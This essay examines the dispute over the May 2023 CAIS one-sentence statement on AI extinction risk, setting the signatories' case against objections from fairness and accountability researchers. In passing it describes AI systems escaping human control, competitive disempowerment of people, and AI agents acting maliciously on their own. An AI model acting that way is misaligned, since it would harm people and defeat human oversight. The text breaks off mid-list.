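# Why fairness and accountability researchers rejected the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk

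## The statement of 30 May 2023 and the researchers who objected

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence open letter: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 researchers, executives and public figures had signed it by that day, including the chief executives of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

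Several researchers who study discrimination and accountability in automated systems immediately rejected the statement. Researchers in their field had spent years documenting harm from AI systems already in use, and few of them had signed. The critics disagreed with the signatories about whether AI could kill everyone and how soon. They also objected that some signatories ran the companies building the technology.

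### The sentence and the list of names

In a short preamble above the sentence, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many risks from AI, but that people could still find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. CAIS wanted to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion", and to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Researchers who worry about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric, even if most of their colleagues privately share the worry, and a public list of names lets them see how many others do.

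The statement does not explain how AI would cause extinction or what anyone should do about it, and neither of CAIS's purposes required it to. The German broadcaster DW noted the omission the same day in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), adding that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The statement was deliberately short because Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The text went first to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month. It then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. According to DW, CAIS timed the release to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology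 Council in Sweden, where politicians expected to discuss regulating AI.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hosted the petition and was also an advocate in this debate. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the organisation's mission as reducing societal-scale risk from AI "through research, field-building, and advocacy". Field-building means bringing more people into AI safety research, and CAIS now offers an introductory course and a computer cluster for this purpose. The press release also states that CAIS checked the signatures by email confirmation or personal contact.

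The published list sorts the signatories under two labels, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are listed as AI Scientists. Sam Altman of OpenAI is listed under Other Notable Figures, as are Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and the philosophers David Chalmers and Peter Singer. A commentary in Undark later that year noted that hundreds of cosigners were listed as AI Scientists. That group includes founders and senior staff of the AI companies concerned, so its members are not all independent of the industry.

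Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also signed, along with the heads of two smaller developers, Inflection AI and Stability AI. CAIS pointed out in its press release that the leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not signed. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, although Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, with him, did.

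### Fairness and accountability research

The researchers who objected came mostly from a field that studies how automated systems discriminate, who is responsible for the results, and how outsiders can audit a system or refuse it. Its main meeting is the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (ACM FAccT). Its organisers describe their subject as systems that shape access to credit, insurance, healthcare, parole, social security and immigration, among other things. They invite lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars as well as computer scientists. They also ask whether institutions should hand a given decision to a computer at all, so a paper may conclude that nobody should build the system it studies.

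The conference grew out of a series of smaller workshops. It first met, under the name FAT* (2018), on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school, where the organisers expected more than 450 people. One of that year's prizes went to a case study of a risk-prediction tool that helps child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen hotline calls about maltreatment. The paper combined a statistical assessment of the tool with an account of its social setting, and the organisers presented it as an example of the work they wanted. Google and Facebook Research were among the conference's funders, so the field has had ties to the industry from the start.

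*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), another paper in the first proceedings, became one of the field's founding results. Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, audited three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Microsoft made one of the three. The two existing collections of test photographs they examined showed mostly lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so a program could score well on them while failing on darker-skinned people.

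They therefore assembled a new collection of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high share of women, and the typical skin colours in the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the human range. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the products of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

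| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company that published only the first row could have presented its product as about 90% accurate for everyone. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection but accounted for well over half of each program's errors. The African parliaments' portraits varied more in quality than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the pattern by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. The pattern held, and everyone Microsoft's program misclassified there was a darker-skinned woman. They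 could not establish the cause from outside the companies. Skin colour might have caused the errors directly, or it might have correlated with facial features and styles of dress that were rare in the companies' training data.

These figures describe no product now on sale, but the approach lasted: an outsider tests a named company's product on a balanced sample and publishes the errors for each group. Much similar work followed. When researchers later wrote a joint letter defending what they regard as a scientific consensus on bias in AI, J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University told Tech Policy Press that the progress of the preceding ten years had been extraordinary. People trained in this tradition expect a claim of harm to involve an identifiable system and an identifiable victim, and the one-sentence warning about future machines included neither.

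### Who objected

Gebru later co-led the Ethical AI team at Google, until what the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) calls a "sudden ouster" in *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021). She founded DAIR a year after the ouster, on 2 December 2021, to do AI research outside the large technology companies, with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and two other charitable funders. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

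Emily Bender is a computational linguist and professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. On the day of the statement's release, she posted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, including "data theft", and that the public should pull off the mask as in a Scooby-Doo cartoon. Goudarzi (2023) reported the post that day in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

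Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, which is responsible for the encrypted messaging service Signal. Google pushed her out of her job as an AI researcher in 2019, according to Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* She told the magazine she would believe the signatories when they quit their jobs and unplugged the data centres.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who sat on FAccT's executive committee, Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote a longer reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They allowed that recent advances had perhaps raised the probability of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but denied that this made preventing it a global priority. Whittaker went further in a speech a few days later, saying there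 was no evidence that malevolent superintelligence was near or would ever come. The critics rejected the statement but disagreed about how much of its premise to accept.

Objections also came from outside this field. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked on the day of the statement's release whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted a retired nuclear scientist and a historian of human extinction, among others.

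### The pause letter and DAIR's reply

The critics had made much of their case two months earlier, against a longer and more specific document. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter", called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also called for new regulators, an auditing system, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. The institute's founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer (Fortune, 2023).

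More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed the open letter within days, though few came from the leading AI companies. Some signatures were forged, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the institute began checking new signatures only afterwards, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. CAIS could avoid the same problem by verifying its own signatories.

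The first work in the pause letter's footnotes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper from the 2021 FAccT proceedings. The paper describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by probability without any grasp of meaning. Its authors included Gebru, Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. They did not welcome the citation. Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted, and called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

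On 31 March four of the paper's authors answered the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI are already present and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that regulators should therefore focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They described the Future of Life Institute as longtermist, in a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced. Longtermism is the view that protecting the very distant future is one of the most important moral tasks today, and they associated it with hopes of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. They endorsed several of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their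 research*.

DAIR circulated this reply again on 30 May as its response to the CAIS statement. The reply's central claim, that responsibility lies with the people who build and deploy AI, applies to both the pause letter and the CAIS statement. Other parts fit the CAIS statement less well. The reply could partly endorse the pause letter's programme, and it mocked the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds". The CAIS sentence contains no programme and no description of the technology, so it gave critics much less to agree with or refute.

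### March to June 2023

- 22 March: the date on the pause letter, which the press reported a week later.
- 31 March: Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published their reply through DAIR.
- Early May: Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation.
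- 16 May: Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee and called for government regulation of AI.
- The week before the statement: Altman and two other OpenAI executives proposed an international agency for AI safety, modelled on the one for nuclear energy.
- 30 May: CAIS released its statement. Bender, DAIR, and Lazar, Howard and Narayanan responded the same day.
- 5 June: Whittaker spoke at the re:publica festival in Berlin, where Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*, heard her present the AI boom as a continuation of the technology companies' assault on digital rights.
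- Mid-June: FAccT met in Chicago and issued a statement of its own, urging policymakers to use the tools for auditing and resisting AI that its researchers had already developed. More than 150 people had signed when VentureBeat reported it, and the list later passed 250. Gebru and Narayanan were on it, and Lazar signed as a member of the executive committee.

The critics brought three charges against the CAIS statement:

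1. It served the companies whose leaders had signed it.
2. It described no mechanism of harm, that is, no sequence of events by which AI would cause extinction.
3. It drew attention away from workers and civil rights.

Another question is why so few fairness and accountability scholars signed the statement, and how much anyone can learn about their reasons from the list of signatories.

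## The signatories' case for a one-sentence warning

The statement's organisers wanted to change what researchers could say in front of colleagues. Much of their case follows from that aim, including their reasons for not including a specific scenario or policy.

### A worry that few researchers voiced

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who taught at Cambridge and now teaches at the University of Montreal, initiated the statement. On 2 February 2026 he testified to the Canadian House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics. He said that human extinction from AI had been a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He thought this had set back public discussion of the risk by years.

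About six weeks before the statement came out, Krueger (2023) had already asked in *Facing AI extinction* why more experts were not speaking up. He recalled a White House press conference at which the press secretary could not help laughing at a question about AI killing everyone on Earth. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

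Both men were involved in the statement, so their account of the silence needs support from elsewhere. A 2022 survey offers some. It found that 82% of researchers who had recently published at two major AI conferences were concerned about risks from highly advanced AI, according to Dorsey's *Are AI Experts Worried About Its Threat to Humanity?* A person can be concerned about such risks without expecting extinction, but the figure suggests that more than a handful of researchers were worried. Hinton kept quiet for a different reason. He held back from criticising any company while Google employed him, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). That was an employee's discretion, and it doesn't show that the profession had a taboo.

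Other testimony points to inattention more than fear. When Krueger first learned about deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, in 2012, he hoped experts would explain why he need not worry. But, as he told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, "nobody in the field was really thinking about this stuff". He had gone to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, and Bengio's recollection agrees with his. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that he read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman AI before it came out. He followed the argument but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

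A public list of signatories can help researchers who have kept quiet out of fear, because they would not be speaking out alone. It can also reach those who have kept quiet because they weren't paying attention. Seeing Hinton and Bengio on the list gives them a reason to look at the argument.

### Ten researchers and a public list

CAIS wrote in its preamble of creating common knowledge, which differs from informing people one by one. Suppose that ten researchers in a department each privately think AI could cause human extinction, but none has told the others. Each takes the others' silence as a sign that they would find the idea ridiculous, so each keeps quiet too and helps to mislead the other nine.

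An anonymous survey would help a little. A researcher who read that most of her colleagues were worried would know she wasn't alone, but she wouldn't know which colleagues agreed with her or whether they had read the survey too, and she might still expect them to laugh. Posting all ten names on the department's door would remove that doubt, because everyone would see the list and see the others reading it. A researcher could then raise the subject by pointing to the list, without first confessing a private fear.

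Many people are reluctant to be the first to sign a public statement. In *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Hendrycks explained how he dealt with this. He estimated who would sign without any friends on the list, who would want two or three, and who would want seven, then approached people in that order over a month or so. He thought the effort would have "completely failed" if he had emailed everyone at once.

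His numbers can be applied to the imaginary department. Suppose two of the ten would sign a blank page, five want to see two names first, and three want to see seven. An organiser who asks them in that order has two names, then seven, then all ten. An organiser who sends all ten the blank page at once gets only two. If one of the two early signers is on holiday, the five who want two names see only one, and the list stops there, although all ten still hold the same opinion.

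The length of such a list therefore depends on the organiser's skill as well as on what people believe. This helps CAIS's case, because the earlier lack of a list was poor evidence that nobody worried, but it also limits what the list can prove. Later signatories knew who had signed before them, so the 350 names are not 350 independent judgements, and the list does not record who declined. The list could make it common knowledge that many prominent people took the risk seriously, but it could not settle whether they were right. ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quoted an interviewee who said the statement showed the matter to be "common knowledge" in the everyday sense of something widely accepted, which is a larger claim than the preamble had made.

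### What brevity gained and what it cost

Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list of demands "dilutes the message". Each demand also gives someone a reason not to sign. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune observed that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance. But it did not ask for a pause, and Altman signed it, as did many other leading figures who had not signed the earlier letter.

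The signatories want very different things, and Altman and Krueger could not both have signed a joint programme. Altman has supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models, which would let the work continue under supervision. Krueger told the Canadian committee that governments should stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at everything. He said one simple way to do this would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that produce them.

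They also disagree about how the disaster would come about. Krueger told Mattila that most people in AI safety think almost exclusively about technical failure, in which engineers lose control of a system that then acts against human interests. He puts more weight on competition. He argues that companies and governments that let AI make their decisions will outdo those that keep people in charge, until people have no say in how society runs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which CAIS published within weeks of the statement, sorts the dangers into four categories. A statement built on any one of these accounts would have given supporters who favored another a reason not to sign.

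This vagueness led Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, to sign the statement even though he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. Within two days, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had read the sentence as a comparison. He thought AI belonged "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that the world could surely spend as much effort on it as it does on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". He also quoted with approval the reply by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who wanted more weight on urgent harms, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

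The list doesn't show how many of the hundreds of other signatories read the sentence as Schneier did. Even those who took "extinction" literally did not commit to a probability. Someone who puts the chance at one in five and someone who puts it at one in a thousand can both call it a global priority. Readers learn less about each signatory's views when people with such different opinions can easily sign the same sentence.

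Governments too could welcome the sentence without promising anything. In its newsletter a week later, the Center for AI Safety reported that British prime minister Rishi Sunak had shared the statement and written that his government was "looking very carefully at this". It also contrasted the laughter at the White House with a new federal research plan that called for work on "existential risk" from AI, though it gave no evidence that the statement had influenced the plan. Krueger had hoped for a stronger reaction. He joined the founding team of Britain's AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, and left in early 2024 after about six months. He told Mattila that the job had kept him from speaking publicly as he wished, and that the institute's technical research and safety testing seemed inadequate to the risk.

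### Pandemics and the atomic bomb

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war showed how large a risk the signatories had in mind, and Hendrycks also used it to argue for acting early. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Institutions take years to build, so governments that wait until a danger is obvious to everyone will have to face it without them.

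The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories includes several people who had worked professionally on older dangers, among them Angela Kane, a former United Nations high representative for disarmament, Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons, and the climate scientist Alan Robock. Their experience qualifies them to judge how hard it is to organise the world against a catastrophe, but less so to judge how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

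The pandemic comparison helps least in judging how likely extinction from AI is. Epidemiologists before 2020 could study many earlier outbreaks, several of which had killed millions. Bengio concedes that AI researchers have no similar record, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves and so no statistics about what is safe. COVID-19 shows that the public can neglect a serious danger, though many neglected dangers are small.

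CAIS illustrated the nuclear comparison with a quote from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, recalling that "the world would not be the same". Oppenheimer was speaking of the first test, in July 1945, when the weapon already existed. Hendrycks wanted AI scientists to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the bomb, and an example from Bengio fits that aim better. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi discussed whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions.

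Bengio, who credits the distinction to Allan Dafoe, uses the story to separate two kinds of caution. A careful scientist asserts only what the evidence supports, and will say that an event with a 10% chance probably won't happen, while a careful decision-maker compares how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction. If precautions cost *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*, they are worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. At 10%, the loss must be more than ten times the cost of preventing it. When the loss is the death of everyone, a much smaller probability is enough to justify precautions.

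On this reasoning, people who disagree widely about the probability can still agree that the risk deserves priority, which is all they had to accept to sign the sentence. But the formula applies only if somebody knows of a precaution that would work and *p* is more than a bare possibility. The cost in the formula also includes whatever else people could have done with the same money and attention, and critics thought that cost high. Physicists settled the disagreement between Fermi and Szilard by experiment in 1942. Bengio accepts that AI researchers cannot run a comparable test, but he argues that they must act anyway, because irreversible damage could occur before they have proof.

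### Harms already present

Signatories denied that warning about extinction had to come at the expense of people AI was already harming. Hendrycks said in BBC News' *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* that present and future risks "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically", and that dealing with some of today's problems would help with later ones. He named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks in the press release, and the newsletter also listed bias and cyberattacks.

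In early June 2023, about a week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made this position somewhat more concrete. Its one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* backed three proposals that others had made. It drew on a policy brief from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that Meredith Whittaker had co-founded, and on the European Union's AI Act, then a draft.

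| Proposal | Origin | Present harms it could reduce | CAIS's safety reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability for developers whose systems cause harm | AI Now Institute | Misinformation, biased decisions | Companies would make safety a priority from the start |
| Regulation of how companies build general-purpose models, including their training data | AI Now Institute | Biased decisions, unpaid use of copyrighted work | Fewer systems would learn a goal their designers did not intend, and development would slow |
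| Human oversight of high-risk automated systems | Draft EU AI Act | Biased decisions, false information | People could detect a hazardous system and disable it |

The newsletter presented these as proposals from "the AI ethics community" and attributed the words about human oversight to AI Now. CAIS's policy page takes those words from the EU's draft, so one of the three proposals came from legislators.

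The overlap is real, and it is most obvious in the rules on training data, which would require the same disclosures whether the regulator feared a biased model or an uncontrollable one. The overlap is smaller for liability. CAIS pointed out that liability could apply to anything from copyright infringement to the making of chemical weapons, but no court could award damages after an extinction. Liability could reduce that risk only indirectly, by making companies more careful about smaller accidents. The signatories had not signed any of these proposals. CAIS published the page under its own name after the critics had objected, and a person could support the statement while opposing all three proposals.

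Bengio, one of the statement's most prominent signatories, had taken up the critics' causes years before he took up extinction risk. In 2019 he and more than two dozen other AI researchers called on Amazon to stop selling its face recognition software to police departments, according to Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019). He also helped steer the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles under which AI should contribute to a just and equitable society. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* lists discrimination and the concentration of power among the harms that AI already causes.

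### What changed Bengio's mind, and where signatories stand now

Bengio signed as a university professor, and his August 2023 essay gives the fullest account of how an academic came to share the worry. He had assumed that AI with human abilities was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then reasoned better, apparently without a fundamentally new design. He revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

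Hinton argued that computers can share what they have learned far faster than people can, since human speech carries only about 39 bits of information per second. This persuaded Bengio that AI would not stop at the human level. After reading more about safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He found this painful to accept because it made him question the value of his life's work, and he suspected that the same discomfort led colleagues to dismiss the idea. He was suspicious of his own reasoning too, and asked people on both sides to examine the motives behind their certainty.

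He has kept to this view. In October 2025, after he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI designs, Futurism's *Godfather of AI Says We’re Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction* reported his warning that building machines smarter than people could lead to humanity's end. In April 2026 he applied Szilard's kind of caution to a smaller probability, telling the podcast host Robert Wiblin that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly was unacceptable to him.

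Hinton has put the probability at 10% to 20%, though he also said that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. It also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

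Krueger's position has hardened most. He told Mattila in 2026 that on the current path the end of humanity was "more likely than not", and he told the Canadian committee that superintelligence was about five years away. The 2023 statement had placed the risk of extinction "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, placed it above other concerns. In his testimony, he asked every nation to make reducing that risk the first aim of its foreign policy. Hendrycks's assurance that present and future risks need not compete fits the 2023 statement better than it fits Krueger's ranking.

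## The critics' case: no such risk, or no such priority

Critics of the statement held two different positions, though press coverage tended to present them as a single camp. Some denied that AI threatened humanity with extinction. Others allowed that it might, but denied that preventing this was one of the world's most pressing tasks. A convincing demonstration that an AI system could escape human control and kill people would refute the first position. Critics who held the second could accept the demonstration and still ask how likely the disaster was, how soon it might come, and what other work would go undone.

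Critics of the statement take both positions in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a set of comments that the British science press office gathered for journalists. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, said that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, said by contrast that the risk of extinction "should indeed be discussed and mitigated", but she thought that fake content, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies deserved the highest priority. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, considered serious harm to people and democracy much more likely than extinction.

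### Denying the risk

Sharkey claimed that no threat exists and that nobody has evidence of one. The second claim is easier to defend. Researchers had shown that AI systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance were inaccurate and biased, but they had no comparable evidence on extinction. However, a lack of evidence counts against a danger only if people would have found evidence of a real danger by now. A doctor who sees no sign of a tumour has good reason to say there is none only after scanning the lung. The machines that worried the signatories did not exist in 2023, so nobody could have observed how they behaved.

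In the same collection, Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, placed the burden of proof on those who doubt the risk instead. He compared future AI to superintelligent aliens with access to the internet, and said it is prudent to regard them as a threat if we cannot prove that they would be unable to eliminate humans. That standard is also too demanding, because nobody can prove that most imaginable catastrophes are impossible.

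The 2026 International AI Safety Report supports Sharkey's view of present systems, but recent cases of malicious AI agents are at least weak evidence for the kind of failure he dismissed.

Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, denied the risk. She told the Science Media Centre that AI systems are computer programs that "do what they are programmed to do", so talk of dangerous AI shifts the blame from the organisations that build it. Her reason is weak for systems that learn from data, because their developers don't write the behaviour line by line and often fail to foresee it. For example, Microsoft's engineers had not programmed its face classifier to fail on darker-skinned women. Aitken's point about blame does not depend on that reason, since a company is still responsible for releasing a system it cannot predict.

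DAIR had made a similar point about responsibility in its reply to the pause letter. This view is about who causes the harm and doesn't address how large the harm could become. If a company built a machine that killed everyone, the company's actions would still have caused the deaths. A person could therefore share DAIR's view of responsibility and still sign the CAIS statement.

Bender's post of 30 May implied that there was no extinction risk but didn't argue the point. It referred to Scooby-Doo cartoons, in which the monster usually turns out to be a person in a costume. She thought the costume hid data theft and, as Goudarzi quoted her, "profligate energy usage, scaling of biases, pollution of the information ecosystem". All these charges against the companies could be true even if their products were also dangerous in the way the signatories feared. In later work with Alex Hanna, DAIR's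 director of research, Bender gave her reasons for thinking the risk wasn't real.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, tried to explain why so many people in AI had come to fear an apocalypse. On the day the statement appeared, Torres wrote in posts that Salon quoted that its signatories would never sign a similar document about harms AI companies were already causing, because they saw those harms as "mere ripples" in a cosmic scheme.

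Torres and Gebru traced this attitude to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. They described them at a public event later in 2023, which the magazine Truthdig transcribed in *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to enhance the human organism radically.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement and emerged in the early 1990s.
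- **Singularitarianism** centres on the "singularity", the point at which an AI begins to improve itself and quickly leaves human intelligence behind.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means a community that tries to improve human reasoning, and has little to do with the older philosophical doctrine of that name.
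- **Effective altruism** is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible, guided by evidence and calculation.
- **Longtermism** is the concern for the very distant future that DAIR had already attacked in its reply to the pause letter.

Their argument starts with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. According to Torres, eugenicists of the early twentieth century developed transhumanism when they began to hope for a species superior to humans. Later movements took up that hope and shared members. Torres's main example was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation.

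Members of these movements expect to realize their hopes through artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or surpass people at a wide range of tasks. Torres cited an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could eventually live in the accessible universe. The 1.3 billion people now living in severe poverty are a tiny fraction of that number, so a longtermist may conclude that almost everything depends on AGI turning out well. This is why Gebru called the promised utopia and the feared apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". She also saw wealthy backers of AI repeatedly become alarmed about a company they did not control and start another. Elon Musk, for example, signed the pause letter and then announced his own AI company.

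On DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which presents their joint paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI still shows the prejudices of the eugenicists. They say it produces systems that harm marginalised groups, and that its members use the language of "safety" to escape accountability.

The writer Ozy Brennan answered them in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in Asterisk magazine. Brennan granted that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state, and compared this to a medieval peasant who would find Republicans and Democrats much alike and notice that both believe in elections. But Brennan argued that sharing a few assumptions does not commit anyone to all seven ideologies, and that many effective altruists who worry about AI do not accept transhumanism. Brennan thought the real disagreement was about facts. Someone who believes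 that AI might kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry about the eight billion people already alive, whatever she thinks about the 10<sup>58</sup> who might live in the future.

The list of signatories gives Brennan some support. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that Bengio had not belonged to the bundle and had suddenly changed his views after talking to Max Tegmark. Bengio attributes much of the change to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Schneier signed although he did not believe AI posed any extinction risk.

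Torres is also an awkward ally for anyone who denies the risk, because Torres shares some of the longtermists' fear while rejecting their vision of paradise. Brennan points out that Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it.

### What a belief's origins can show

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a belief by where it came from when its origin has no bearing on its truth. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany introduced some, but independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and we would have found this out even if the Nazi party had never existed.

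Origins do sometimes matter, and *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) explains when. A belief's history supports it if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. If a woman with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat in daylight, the cat is probably there. A belief's history counts against it in the same way only if the process produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, and few processes are that bad. Most poor methods are haphazard. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time, so learning that somebody relied on one gives us no reason to believe the opposite of its answer.

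If Gebru and Torres are right that the fear of extinction spread among people who wanted a cosmic destiny, those people's agreement would be weak evidence for the risk, because they did not reach their judgments independently. The CAIS statement listed its signatories but gave no argument, so a reader who took the risk seriously only because so many experts had signed would have less reason to do so. That would not show that the risk was small, however, and to judge its size she would have to examine AI systems themselves.

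Klement suggests an exception for an astrologer who makes a very detailed prediction. Most such predictions are false, so an astrologer with no insight into the future will usually be wrong. The exception might apply to someone who predicted from ideology alone that a superintelligence would arrive in a certain year and kill people in a certain way. It hardly applies to a sentence about a "risk" that gives no date or method. A supporter of the statement would also be committing the fallacy if they attributed Gebru's and Whittaker's objections to resentment at Google for forcing them out.

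Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on anyone's history. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, they write that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application by standard principles. They argue that nobody can test AGI for safety this way because nobody has defined it. Krueger and other signatories who want to stop the development of superintelligence could accept this reason not to build AGI without changing their views.

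### The essay by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan

The most developed case against the priority came from Lazar and colleagues on the day of the statement. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. A global priority must be urgent as well as important.
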